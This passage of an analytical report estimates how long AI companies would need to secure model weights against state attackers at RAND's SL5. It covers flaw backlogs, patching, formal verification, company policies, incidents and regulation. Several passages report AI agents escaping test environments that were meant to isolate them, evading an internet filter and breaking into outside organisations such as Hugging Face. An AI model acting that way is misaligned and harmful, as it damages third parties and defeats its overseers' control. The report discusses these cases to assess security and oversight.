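The company can do better than this if it repairs the worst flaws first. If a quarter of the flaws are serious, as in the Glasswing survey, the AI finds 250 serious flaws a month, and the engineers can repair each one as it arrives, leaving only the less serious flaws to wait. However, someone must first judge how serious each flaw is, and a skilled attacker can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious one.

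New flaws make the backlog take much longer to clear. If developers add 200 a month, the total shrinks by only 100 a month and takes 100 months, or more than eight years, to clear. A company whose AI tools help it write more code could therefore need a decade to clear its backlog, even with excellent repair tools. Android's memory errors fell so quickly because the team had almost stopped adding them to new code.

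The backlog of reported flaws in open-source software is still growing. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers repaired about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need until August 2030 to repair the 4,458 that were open in November, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. That estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because some of the reports are mistaken or describe problems that maintainers will choose not to fix.

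Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic's customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. An AI company can quickly repair the training software it wrote itself, but for Linux it has to either wait for others to make the repairs or maintain its own patched version indefinitely.

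### Installing repairs everywhere

A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. An official at ARPA-H, the American health research agency that helped run DARPA's competition, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that health-care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, and other sectors 60 to 90 days. With delays that long, writing a patch in 45 minutes rather than a week does little to shorten the total time.

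The time available for this step is shrinking. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch comes out, down from 45. An organisation that takes 60 to 90 days to install patches would then run software with a fully documented flaw for one to two months. Anthropic accepts that some repairs need longer, such as those to critical infrastructure or to the documents that define internet protocols.

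An AI company controls its own machines, so it can install an urgent repair within days if it is willing to interrupt the work running on them. SL5 makes this harder, because updates must pass the controls on the isolated network and the signing rules of the weight enclaves. AI also makes it riskier to leave software unchanged between rebuilds, as in RAND's inference centre, because an attacker with a copy can keep searching it for flaws until the next rebuild.

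### Rewriting old code and proving new code

AI could also remove whole classes of flaw by translating old programs into a safer language. In July 2026, an AI-assisted port moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust, covering 535,496 lines in 11 days. At that speed, porting the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take a little over two years.

Checking such a translation takes longer than producing it. If a reviewer can read 200 lines of unfamiliar code in an hour, reviewing Bun would take about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. Linux would take 200,000 hours, or more than 100 person-years. A rich company could afford that, but it would also have to test the result on a very wide range of hardware and either persuade thousands of Linux developers to adopt it or maintain it without them.

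Bun's fast port is strong evidence that translation no longer has to take decades, but it doesn't show much about how secure the translated code will be. Automated tests can confirm that the new program still does what it should, but they rarely show that an attacker can't make it do something else. Rust lets programmers switch off its memory checks in marked sections of code, and a hurried translation may contain many such sections. A faithful translation also copies the original's logic errors.

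Formal verification is different because a computer checks the proof. If an AI model writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it, so no one has to read thousands of steps to find the mistake. If AI cut the human work on proofs to a tenth, a guard device that would have taken 34 person-years would take about three and a half, which a small team could finish in a year. Repairing a proof after each change would also take less work, so companies could verify components that they update regularly. Even with that reduction, Linux would need about 2,800 person-years, and people would still have to write and check the specification.

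This makes AI most useful for the small, critical parts on which the SL5 design already relies. AI also helps more there than in ordinary bug-hunting, because a finished proof rules out every flaw of a given kind, while a search can miss some.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI can carry out attacks as well as find flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has two simulated networks in which a model must complete a multi-step attack. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both from start to finish. ETV Bharat reported that in another test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 trials of multi-stage operations when Anthropic had lifted its usual safeguards for approved testers. Both tests were simulations, so neither shows how well a model would do against a company whose security staff are trying to detect it.

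Defenders have an advantage because they hold the source code of their own software, know how their systems fit together, and can search new code for flaws before releasing it. They may also get the best models first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, but vetted defenders can apply for versions with fewer restrictions. In the trials with Opus 5.5, the safeguards on the ordinary version stopped every task at the first prompt.

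These advantages are smaller against a state. Open-source code is as visible to attackers as to defenders, and states have stolen private code before, including some of Microsoft's. A state can also build its own AI models, or steal one and ignore the company's access rules, so having a model that excels at finding flaws gives states a reason to target a company. Anthropic expected in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, which would limit the defenders' head start to months.

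Attackers also have less to do. A defender has to repair every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one for each barrier. Attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw, then target anyone who hasn't installed it. If an attack fails, they can usually try another. They don't need a maintainer's approval or a test on old hardware, whereas a person had to review and approve every patch in an Anthropic scanning programme from August (TNW, 2026).

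The effect on the strongest states depends largely on whether defenders find the same flaws the states are hiding. Suppose a state secretly holds 20 flaws in software that an AI company uses. If defenders have a 10% chance of finding and repairing each one in a year, about 15 are left after three years. If AI raises the chance to 60%, about one is left. The state can use its own AI to look for replacements, but it will find fewer each year if the supply of flaws is running out.

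Some evidence suggests that different searchers are finding the same flaws. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its shorter deadlines, saying that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. VulnCheck found that the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September 2026 to more than 1,600 in November, though part of that jump could reflect when Anthropic updated its records. In the long run, this overlap favours the three-year view, because a repair can stop a state from using a flaw it had found independently. Until maintainers make the repair, however, the overlap means that more attackers know about the flaw.

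So far, criminals and spies have made little visible use of these discoveries. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. That suggests the surge in reported flaws has not yet caused a surge in attacks, but it is weaker evidence about top-priority state operations, which are designed to go unnoticed.

Defenders can also use AI attackers to test themselves. Human teams could never stage the 700 or so realistic attempts needed to confirm that one route is secure enough, but AI agents could run that many against a copy of a company's network. The same model tends to try the same things, so 700 runs would not be 700 independent tests. They would also miss any method that only a state knows, but they would still expose more ordinary mistakes than the four exercises a year that Nevo proposed.

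AI could also cancel some of these gains by letting attackers do more with the same money. RAND defined its attackers partly by how much they can spend. If a criminal group with $1 million can soon do what once took an intelligence agency $10 million, a company will need SL4 measures to stop attackers that SL3 measures used to stop. It would have to improve its defences every year to stay at the same level.

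### What AI hardly changes

Better software would do little to stop intrusions through people, suppliers and buildings. AI can help to watch for disloyal employees, but spies are so rare that most alarms are likely to be false. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of them a spy, and a monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones each month. Investigators would have to look into about 120 false alarms a year, and they might still miss the spy, who could behave normally the whole time. AI can't tell whether an employee is loyal or whether a foreign service has threatened a relative. AI agents with broad access to a company's systems are also a new kind of insider, and some agents have already left the environments their makers built to contain them.

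Chips and buildings take a long time to make for physical reasons. AI may help engineers design a chip and check it for mistakes, but a factory still needs months to make it, and an update may not be able to fix a flaw in the finished circuit. Better code also can't speed up pouring concrete, shielding thousands of racks or delivering back-ordered components. Managers also have to decide to impose strict rules, and staff have to learn to work under them.

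The company is not ready until the slowest of these tasks is finished. Suppose the building takes 40 months, the chips 36 and the software 30. If AI cuts the software work to three months, the company is still not ready until month 40. AI would bring the date forward only if the software became good enough that the company could do without some of the other protections, such as special chips that keep working safely after an intruder has taken over the server. A company could justify that only if it had good evidence that intruders could no longer take over its servers. No company could have had such evidence in November 2026, when most of the reported open-source flaws were still unrepaired.

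## What AI companies and governments have done up to late 2026

In May 2025, Thiergart gave the SL5 Task Force three years, and by late 2026 about half of that time had passed. In that time, Anthropic had built a prototype of an isolated research environment, and the US government had drafted guidance on securing AI data centres. OpenAI's AI agents had also escaped from a test and broken into another company.

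### Estimates of present security levels

AI companies rarely say where they stand on RAND's scale, so most published estimates are outsiders' guesses. In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic in 2022, made an "informed guess" that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, based on her own dealings with the companies, Thiergart thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower.

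Later that year, the online post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and accepted Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2. In mid-2026, the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at about SL3.

| Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Most companies between SL2 and SL3 | Ladish's view from outside |
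| May 2025 | Most finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 | Thiergart's contacts with companies |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI slightly above SL2, Google DeepMind at SL2 | Companies' public statements |
| Mid-2026 | About SL3 | Companies' public statements and reported incidents |

None of these estimates rests on a published audit. Thiergart also runs a project to raise security, so she has some reason to stress how far companies still have to go. A single number can also mislead, because a company's protection may be strong in one place and weak in another. *Closing the AI Security Gap* noted that Anthropic already allowed only approved software to run, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave, but it did so in the network, and SL4 calls for a hardware limit.

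The guesses put the leading companies about half a level higher in mid-2026 than in early 2024, but they are too rough to support a forecast. Those from 2024 and 2025 are consistent with no progress between the two years. If the half-level gain is real and the pace holds, the remaining two levels would take about nine years. The growth in security staff is clearer. Anthropic had two part-time security staff in early 2022 and a few dozen full-time by February 2024, when it planned to double the team again.

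### Anthropic's promises and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic has published more about its security than its main competitors have, so outsiders can track its promises more easily. It issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures.

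Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. The security part of ASL-3 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns, but not a state operation aimed specifically at Anthropic.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Several people would have to approve any access to model weights, and the access would be temporary. Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly. Anthropic would also place fake weights in its systems, so that anyone looking for the real ones would set off an alarm. Much of the list resembles RAND's SL3.

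On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard covered. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* presumed that Anthropic changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one.

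Anthropic gave a different reason. It was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. It also argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model. This reasoning is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers but does little to address the threat from states, which have often got what they wanted through a single well-placed insider.

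Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, and turned RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) from a requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI stressed that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had.

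Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to competition. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
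- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race where some competitors are careless, which is roughly what Anthropic expects. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

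For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that companies ensure that theft of their weights, even by thieves backed by a top-tier state, won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It thinks this would probably mean SL4, but on RAND's scale only SL5 addresses a leading state's top-priority operations. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on which states have joined a credible safety regime, since companies would not need to treat those states as threats, but no such regime existed in late 2026.

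### Anthropic's isolated prototype

Anthropic's rewritten policy requires the company to publish dated goals and grade itself on them. These goals are the best public evidence of whether a frontier company thinks it can work in isolation, as SL5 requires.

One goal was to build a mock secure research environment by 15 May 2026. That month, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that its staff could work on more urgent improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. Thiergart's three years also end in May 2028, two years after Anthropic wrote this, so one of the companies the plan is meant to serve doubted that isolated networks, a central part of the plan, would be ready on time.

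By October, Anthropic had reported building a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and examining the systems that would take longest to change for air-gapped work. It also reported that it had listed the controls it needed and started putting them into its real systems. Most of the effort went into running workloads in the prototype to find out how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. Anthropic gave no figure for that reduction, and it had not built matching physical security. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

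That last step is closer to RAND's secure inference centre than to SL5 for training and research. If Anthropic takes it in 2027, it will be well ahead of the multi-decade timeline for securing inference, which is the easier half of the problem. Security at that level for training and research, where hundreds of researchers change code every day, exists only as a prototype.

Anthropic also built a system that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help the company detect tampering. As part of this work, it began signing all the text its models send and receive internally. The signatures have revealed one rare, harmless fault.

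Anthropic's largest security goal is a general hardening of its internal systems by 1 July 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, some details of which it has withheld. In October it added physical security at data centres, because it is building more of its own. Yet Anthropic thinks AI might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the most valuable models could arrive several months before the hardening is finished.

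### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Google DeepMind's framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. The recommendations start at SL2 and reach about SL4 for AI that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. Nevo criticised the lower end of this range, where DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that substantially helps someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders.

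OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". It describes the kinds of control each level needs but sets no RAND level. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* pointed out that OpenAI did not say which attackers it believed it could stop. The framework requires extra security for a Critical model during development, even if no one outside the company will ever use it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomed this rule as unusual but found the details vague or missing. OpenAI has since had to apply the rule to GPT-6 Astra, which it named on 1 September 2026 as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

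| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest RAND level named | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | None | SL4, for AI that does research almost alone |
| Attackers covered now | Most attackers | Not stated | Professional but opportunistic hackers (SL2, by its own account in 2025) |
| Attackers left out | Sophisticated insiders and targeted state operations | Not stated | Criminal syndicates, insiders and states |
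| What triggers more security | A capability or usage threshold on its list | A High or Critical capability | A dangerous capability on its list |

Other companies have made similar promises. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists the security of model weights as one of the elements they share. xAI, for example, has claimed that its security is enough to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state. None of the three companies in the table has promised to reach SL5 by any date.

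### Thefts, leaks and an escape

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but anyone who could read those messages could collect algorithmic insights without access to the model weights. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not disclose the breach publicly, and the New York Times revealed it in July 2024. OpenAI believed that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

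Google lost far more to one employee, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres over about a year from May 2022. He pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile he was working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. Google discovered the extent of the copying only around the end of 2023. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

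Google was well into its BeyondCorp rebuild when this happened, and many people in the field consider it a leader in security. But BeyondCorp's checks would not stop an employee with legitimate access and a company laptop. His method was simple, and a company at SL3 should be able to catch a lone insider like this.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* described three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about the flaw-finding model Claude Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened it to selected partners. The group could use the model but did not get its weights.

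Each of these incidents took only a mistake, a contractor or one determined employee, far less than a top-priority state operation. No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, although Ladish said in 2024 that he expected it had already happened. The known cases are therefore good evidence that companies had not fully secured themselves at SL2 and SL3, but they provide little evidence about how SL4 or SL5 measures would perform.

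The most unusual failure came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. METR reviewed the incident and reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

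This matters for theft because a thief also has to get data out of a supposedly closed environment unnoticed. The agents did this, and OpenAI took a week to identify them. The incident shows that a leading company could wrongly believe it had isolated a system. It doesn't show that the SL5 design would fail, because a test environment is much easier to escape from than a weight enclave with a hardware limit on outgoing data.

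Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted disruption to their work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. After another agent got past a filter on its internet access in September, OpenAI stopped all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

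Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A company with 5,000 employees would need about 750 to match Microsoft's effort. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Anthropic already had a security team and some of the 150 work on other problems. But a company that can move that many engineers at once can expand its security work quickly if its managers decide to.

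These pauses count against jbash's prediction that AI companies would refuse any security that interfered with their work. But they followed public embarrassment and lasted only weeks. SL5 would slow research for as long as a company used it, and managers would have to accept that before anything had gone wrong.

### Why companies spend too little on security

AI companies have their own reason to protect their weights, because the weights are expensive. Ladish thought this was enough to get companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5. If a foreign state used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power stations, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

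Competition makes this worse. Ladish guessed that a company might have to spend a third of its budget on SL5. That would leave less money for chips and researchers, and its competitors might not do the same. He called this a "tragedy of the commons", in which each company does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up exposed.

A calculation shows how little one careful company can achieve. Take the earlier example of four companies with equally good models, each the target of a top-priority operation by the same state. Suppose now that an ordinary company has a 20% chance of keeping its weights for two years, while one that has paid for strong protection has an 85% chance. If the outcomes are independent, the state's chance of getting at least one model is:

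| Companies with strong protection | Chance that the state gets a model |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| One | 99.3% |
| Two | 97.1% |
| Three | 87.7% |
| All four | 47.8% |

The first company to protect itself lowers the state's chance of success by about half a percentage point, and the last lowers it by 40 points, so each company would rather wait for the others. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* similarly argues that even a company devoted to safety shouldn't adopt SL5 alone.

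The result depends on the models being equally good. A state that steals from a company in second place still lacks the best model, so a clear leader does much more good by protecting itself. That fits Anthropic's promise to delay if it is well ahead. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of strong security against criminals, who can't afford four such operations.

A company can reduce the cost by protecting some models more than others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposed that companies start with internal models that are more dangerous than anything they sell, such as versions without safeguards, and secure them against at least the OC4 class of attacker. Few if any customers depend on these models, so stricter rules would reduce revenue less. But researchers need them and would have to put up with the delays.

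The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, argued that only the government has the intelligence and legal powers to deal with foreign states. It called for intelligence agencies to warn AI companies about operations against them. It also called for the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, with one agency in charge of helping to protect it, as the Energy Department does for electricity companies.

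### What governments have done about it

Governments have dealt with similar incentives in other dangerous industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear sites, chemical plants and health care. Government agencies or industry bodies had set them up because they believed market forces would not produce enough security. The regimes worked less well when they lacked clear requirements, inspections, penalties or a capable organisation in charge.

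Mitch and colleagues then compared four approaches for AI. Standards backed by a new law would give the most protection and have the best chance of stopping states, but they would cost companies the most. The government could instead set conditions for companies that sell to it, but this would protect only the companies that chose to sell to it. Industry-run certification would probably have weaker standards, to attract more members. Self-regulation with some government help would cost companies the least but give the least protection.

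The United States has so far stayed close to the last of these. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It said centres used for military and intelligence work must resist attacks by the most capable states. The plan gave tasks to federal agencies but imposed no duties on AI companies.

A year later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, published a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Guo and Tomlinson wrote that established standards for AI data centre security did not yet exist. They compared AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and listed the main additional threats, including attacks through the small management processors used to control each server remotely, data left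 in the memory of shared chips, and interception of the links between sites that train one model together.

The draft recommends measures such as confidential computing, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval for critical actions. It names state-sponsored attackers among the threats but does not say how strong an attacker a centre should be able to stop. It covers only the computing systems and leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to other work. Companies do not have to follow it. The public could comment until 25 September 2026, and the draft gives no date for a final version.

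NIST published its threat analysis for supercomputers in 2024 and the matching security controls in 2026. If it takes as long with AI data centres, it will publish their controls in 2028 or later. A company that wants a secure site by then has to start building without them. It could use the Task Force's draft instead, or RAND's standard for SL3, which is also voluntary.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. An auditor with access to confidential information could still replace some guesses about security levels with evidence, if the companies let it publish the results.

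Binding rules exist in California and the European Union. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, and to follow what they publish. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable models and the infrastructure behind them. This duty began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, when it sent out requests about security practices. The Commission can fine a company for giving false answers to a formal request, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

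| Measure | Binding on AI companies? | Attacker addressed | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | No | The most capable states, for military and intelligence centres | Published July 2025 |
| NIST draft SP 800-239 | No | Includes state-sponsored attackers, but sets no level | Still a draft |
| RAND's SL3 standard | No | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Available for companies to adopt |
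| White House accord | No | None specified | Signed September 2026 |
| California's law | Yes | Anyone inside or outside the company, but sets no level | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Left largely to the company | Enforceable since August 2026 |

The two binding regimes, California's and the EU's, leave the most important choice, the security goal, to the companies. Signatories of the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, write their own goal, which must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A company could probably satisfy both regimes at SL3, and neither sets a deadline for doing better.

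## Which observations would favour three years and which would favour decades

California and the EU do not require AI companies to show by any date that they can resist state intrusion, so deciding between the two views requires other evidence. Nobody has publicly shown a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but both views predict this, so it is weak evidence for either.

### Why the lack of known thefts proves little

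Suppose a company has finished the protections that the three-year view recommends. On that view, a state has a 15% chance of stealing its weights over the next two years. On the multi-decade view, the chance is 80%. Suppose also that 30% of such thefts become public. The chance that the public hears of no theft is then

three-year view: 1 − 0.15 × 0.30 = 95.5%

multi-decade view: 1 − 0.80 × 0.30 = 76%.

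The ratio between the two, 95.5 / 76, is only 1.26. This is called a likelihood ratio, and it measures how far an observation should shift someone's opinion. A person who thought the two views equally likely should now give the three-year view a 56% probability. To reach odds of ten to one in its favour, that person would need about ten quiet two-year periods in a row, or 20 years. A public theft would shift opinion much more, because it is 5.3 times as likely on the multi-decade view. It would lower the probability of the three-year view from 50% to 16%.

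The 30% is an assumption, and the ratio depends heavily on it.

| Share of thefts that become public | No known theft, three-year view | No known theft, multi-decade view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.3% | 96% | 1.03 |
| 30% | 95.5% | 76% | 1.26 |
| 90% | 86.5% | 28% | 3.09 |

For the strongest states, 5% may be closer to the truth, since most of the top-level attacks known to RAND's experts stayed secret. The known leaks of AI models became public because copies spread online, whereas a state that stole a model would have strong reason to keep its copy secret. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

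The company might not know about a theft either. FAI warned that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate systems may be infeasible at an AI data centre's data rates. Or perhaps no state has made a serious attempt. If the chance that one tries is only 50%, both chances of theft halve and the ratio falls from 1.26 to 1.11. Lists of known breaches have the opposite defect, because they leave out most failed attempts.

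### What a red-team exercise can show

A red-team exercise, like the attacks DARPA arranged on the helicopter, avoids most of the uncertainty about real thefts because its organisers know that an attack took place and whether it worked.

The American cybersecurity agency CISA ran such an exercise against a federal agency in 2023. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* describes it as a long simulation of state attackers, run without warning the defenders. According to CISA, the team got in through a known flaw in a web server that the agency had not updated. It then reached some of the agency's most sensitive servers, which SecurityWeek reported had no noticeable extra protection, and broke into two partner organisations. The agency's security staff had not noticed the intrusion when CISA told them about it five months after the start, so until then the agency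 could honestly have said that it knew of no break-in. CISA (2024) reported that in another exercise its team reached the dashboard that an American infrastructure operator uses to control physical equipment.

A successful red-team attack is strong evidence that a state could get in too, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the team may have been weaker than a state. The Pentagon has the most experience with this problem. Its testing office, DOT&E, carried out more than 50 cyber assessments for its fiscal 2018 report and found that its red teams were still less capable than advanced state attackers, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk reported that some red teams were finding it harder to break in, but that DOT&E did not think the defences were improving faster than foreign attackers. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E was still asking for more red-team resources to imitate increasingly advanced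 threats.

To see how much the red team's strength matters, suppose a team as capable as a top state would succeed, as before, 15% of the time if the three-year view is right and 80% of the time if the multi-decade view is right. A much weaker team might succeed 5% of the time on the three-year view and 30% on the multi-decade view.

| Red team | If the attack fails, odds shift towards three years by | If the attack succeeds, odds shift towards decades by |
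|---|---|---|
| As capable as a top state | 4.3 times | 5.3 times |
| Much weaker | 1.4 times | 6 times |

An AI company learns a great deal when a weak team's attack succeeds, but a failed attack by such a team is little more informative than two years without a known theft. A company that announces it has passed a test therefore needs to say who attacked it, for how long and with what access.

The government exercises that Nevo proposed would include attacks with an insider's login, to test whether the defences could stop a disloyal employee. But even the NSA and the CIA couldn't imitate every state attack. They can't lawfully threaten an employee's family, and they can't tamper with a chip years before a company buys it. They might also hold back their most valuable software flaws, because the company would repair any flaw they used. A state attacker may know methods that the agencies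 don't. The result also applies only to the system the agencies attacked, which an AI company may rebuild within months.

The government would also have to find the testers. Staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the "depth and breadth" of DOT&E's oversight, according to a June 2026 Government Accountability Office report described in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). DOT&E has also said it lacks the data to evaluate how well Cyber Command's own network of cyber-warfare systems would withstand an attack. If the Pentagon can't fully test its own systems, the government would probably need new money and staff to run regular exercises against several AI companies.

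### What the record of similar projects predicts

Red-team exercises can test a defence only after someone has built it, but reference-class forecasting can estimate beforehand when it will be built. A forecaster chooses a group of finished projects that resemble the new one, measures how far their results differed from their plans, and adjusts the new plan accordingly. The forecaster ignores most details of the new plan, because planners who concentrate on them tend not to allow for problems they haven't imagined.

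Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who studies large projects, has collected much of the data. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) covers public-sector IT projects that lasted about three years on average. The typical project met its budget but took 24% longer than planned. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011), one IT project in six was an extreme case, and these cost 200% more than planned on average and took almost 70% longer. Nuclear power plants, which like an SL5 site combine complex construction with strict safety and security rules, cost 120% more than planned and took 65% longer on average, according to the passage from Flyvbjerg's 2023 book in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

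Applying these figures to the three years that Thiergart gave in May 2025 yields the following dates:

| Reference class | Average delay | Length of a three-year plan | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical public-sector IT project | 24% | 3.7 years | Early 2029 |
| Nuclear power plants | 65% | 5 years | Spring 2030 |
| IT projects with extreme cost overruns | Almost 70% | 5.1 years | Mid-2030 |

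*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared the planned and actual costs of 4,677 IT projects. The median project cost what its planners expected, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate because 495 projects cost more than twice as much as planned. The researchers suggested that these large overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a problem in one part spreads. The SL5 plan has many such dependencies. For example, a late chip could force engineers to redesign the software and the rules for staff.

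A later study, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), compared IT with 22 other kinds of project and concluded that IT had the highest risk of extreme overruns. According to Percival's summary in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, only 41% of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects. But 18% of the IT projects overran by more than half, and those overran by 453% on average.

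The 2022 data also show how often three years might turn into decades. The researchers had planned and actual durations for 962 projects. Among those that ran more than 8% late, the delays fitted a power law, a curve on which extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. On that curve, the share of late projects that take more than x times as long as planned is

(x / 1.08)^−2.3.

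| Actual time for a three-year plan | Share of late projects that take longer |
|---|---|
| 4.5 years | 47% |
| 6 years | 24% |
| 15 years | 3% |
| 30 years | 0.6% |

The record of late projects gives good reason to read "three years" as four to six, but hardly any reason to read it as 30. Anyone defending the multi-decade view has to argue that securing an AI company is a different kind of task from delivering an IT system.

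The researchers left out cancelled projects, and a project that nobody knows how to finish is usually cancelled. Such data would not include the Air Force's cancelled attempt to rebuild Multics, for example. The firms in the sample may also be better than average at managing projects, since only 29 of the 367 that the researchers approached agreed to share their records.

The forecast therefore depends largely on the choice of reference class. An SL5 data centre will probably be a few years late if it is like other secure buildings. If securing the research inside it is like securing general-purpose software, there is no completed example on record to base a forecast on. Google's BeyondCorp, which had moved half of the company's devices after six years, falls in between.

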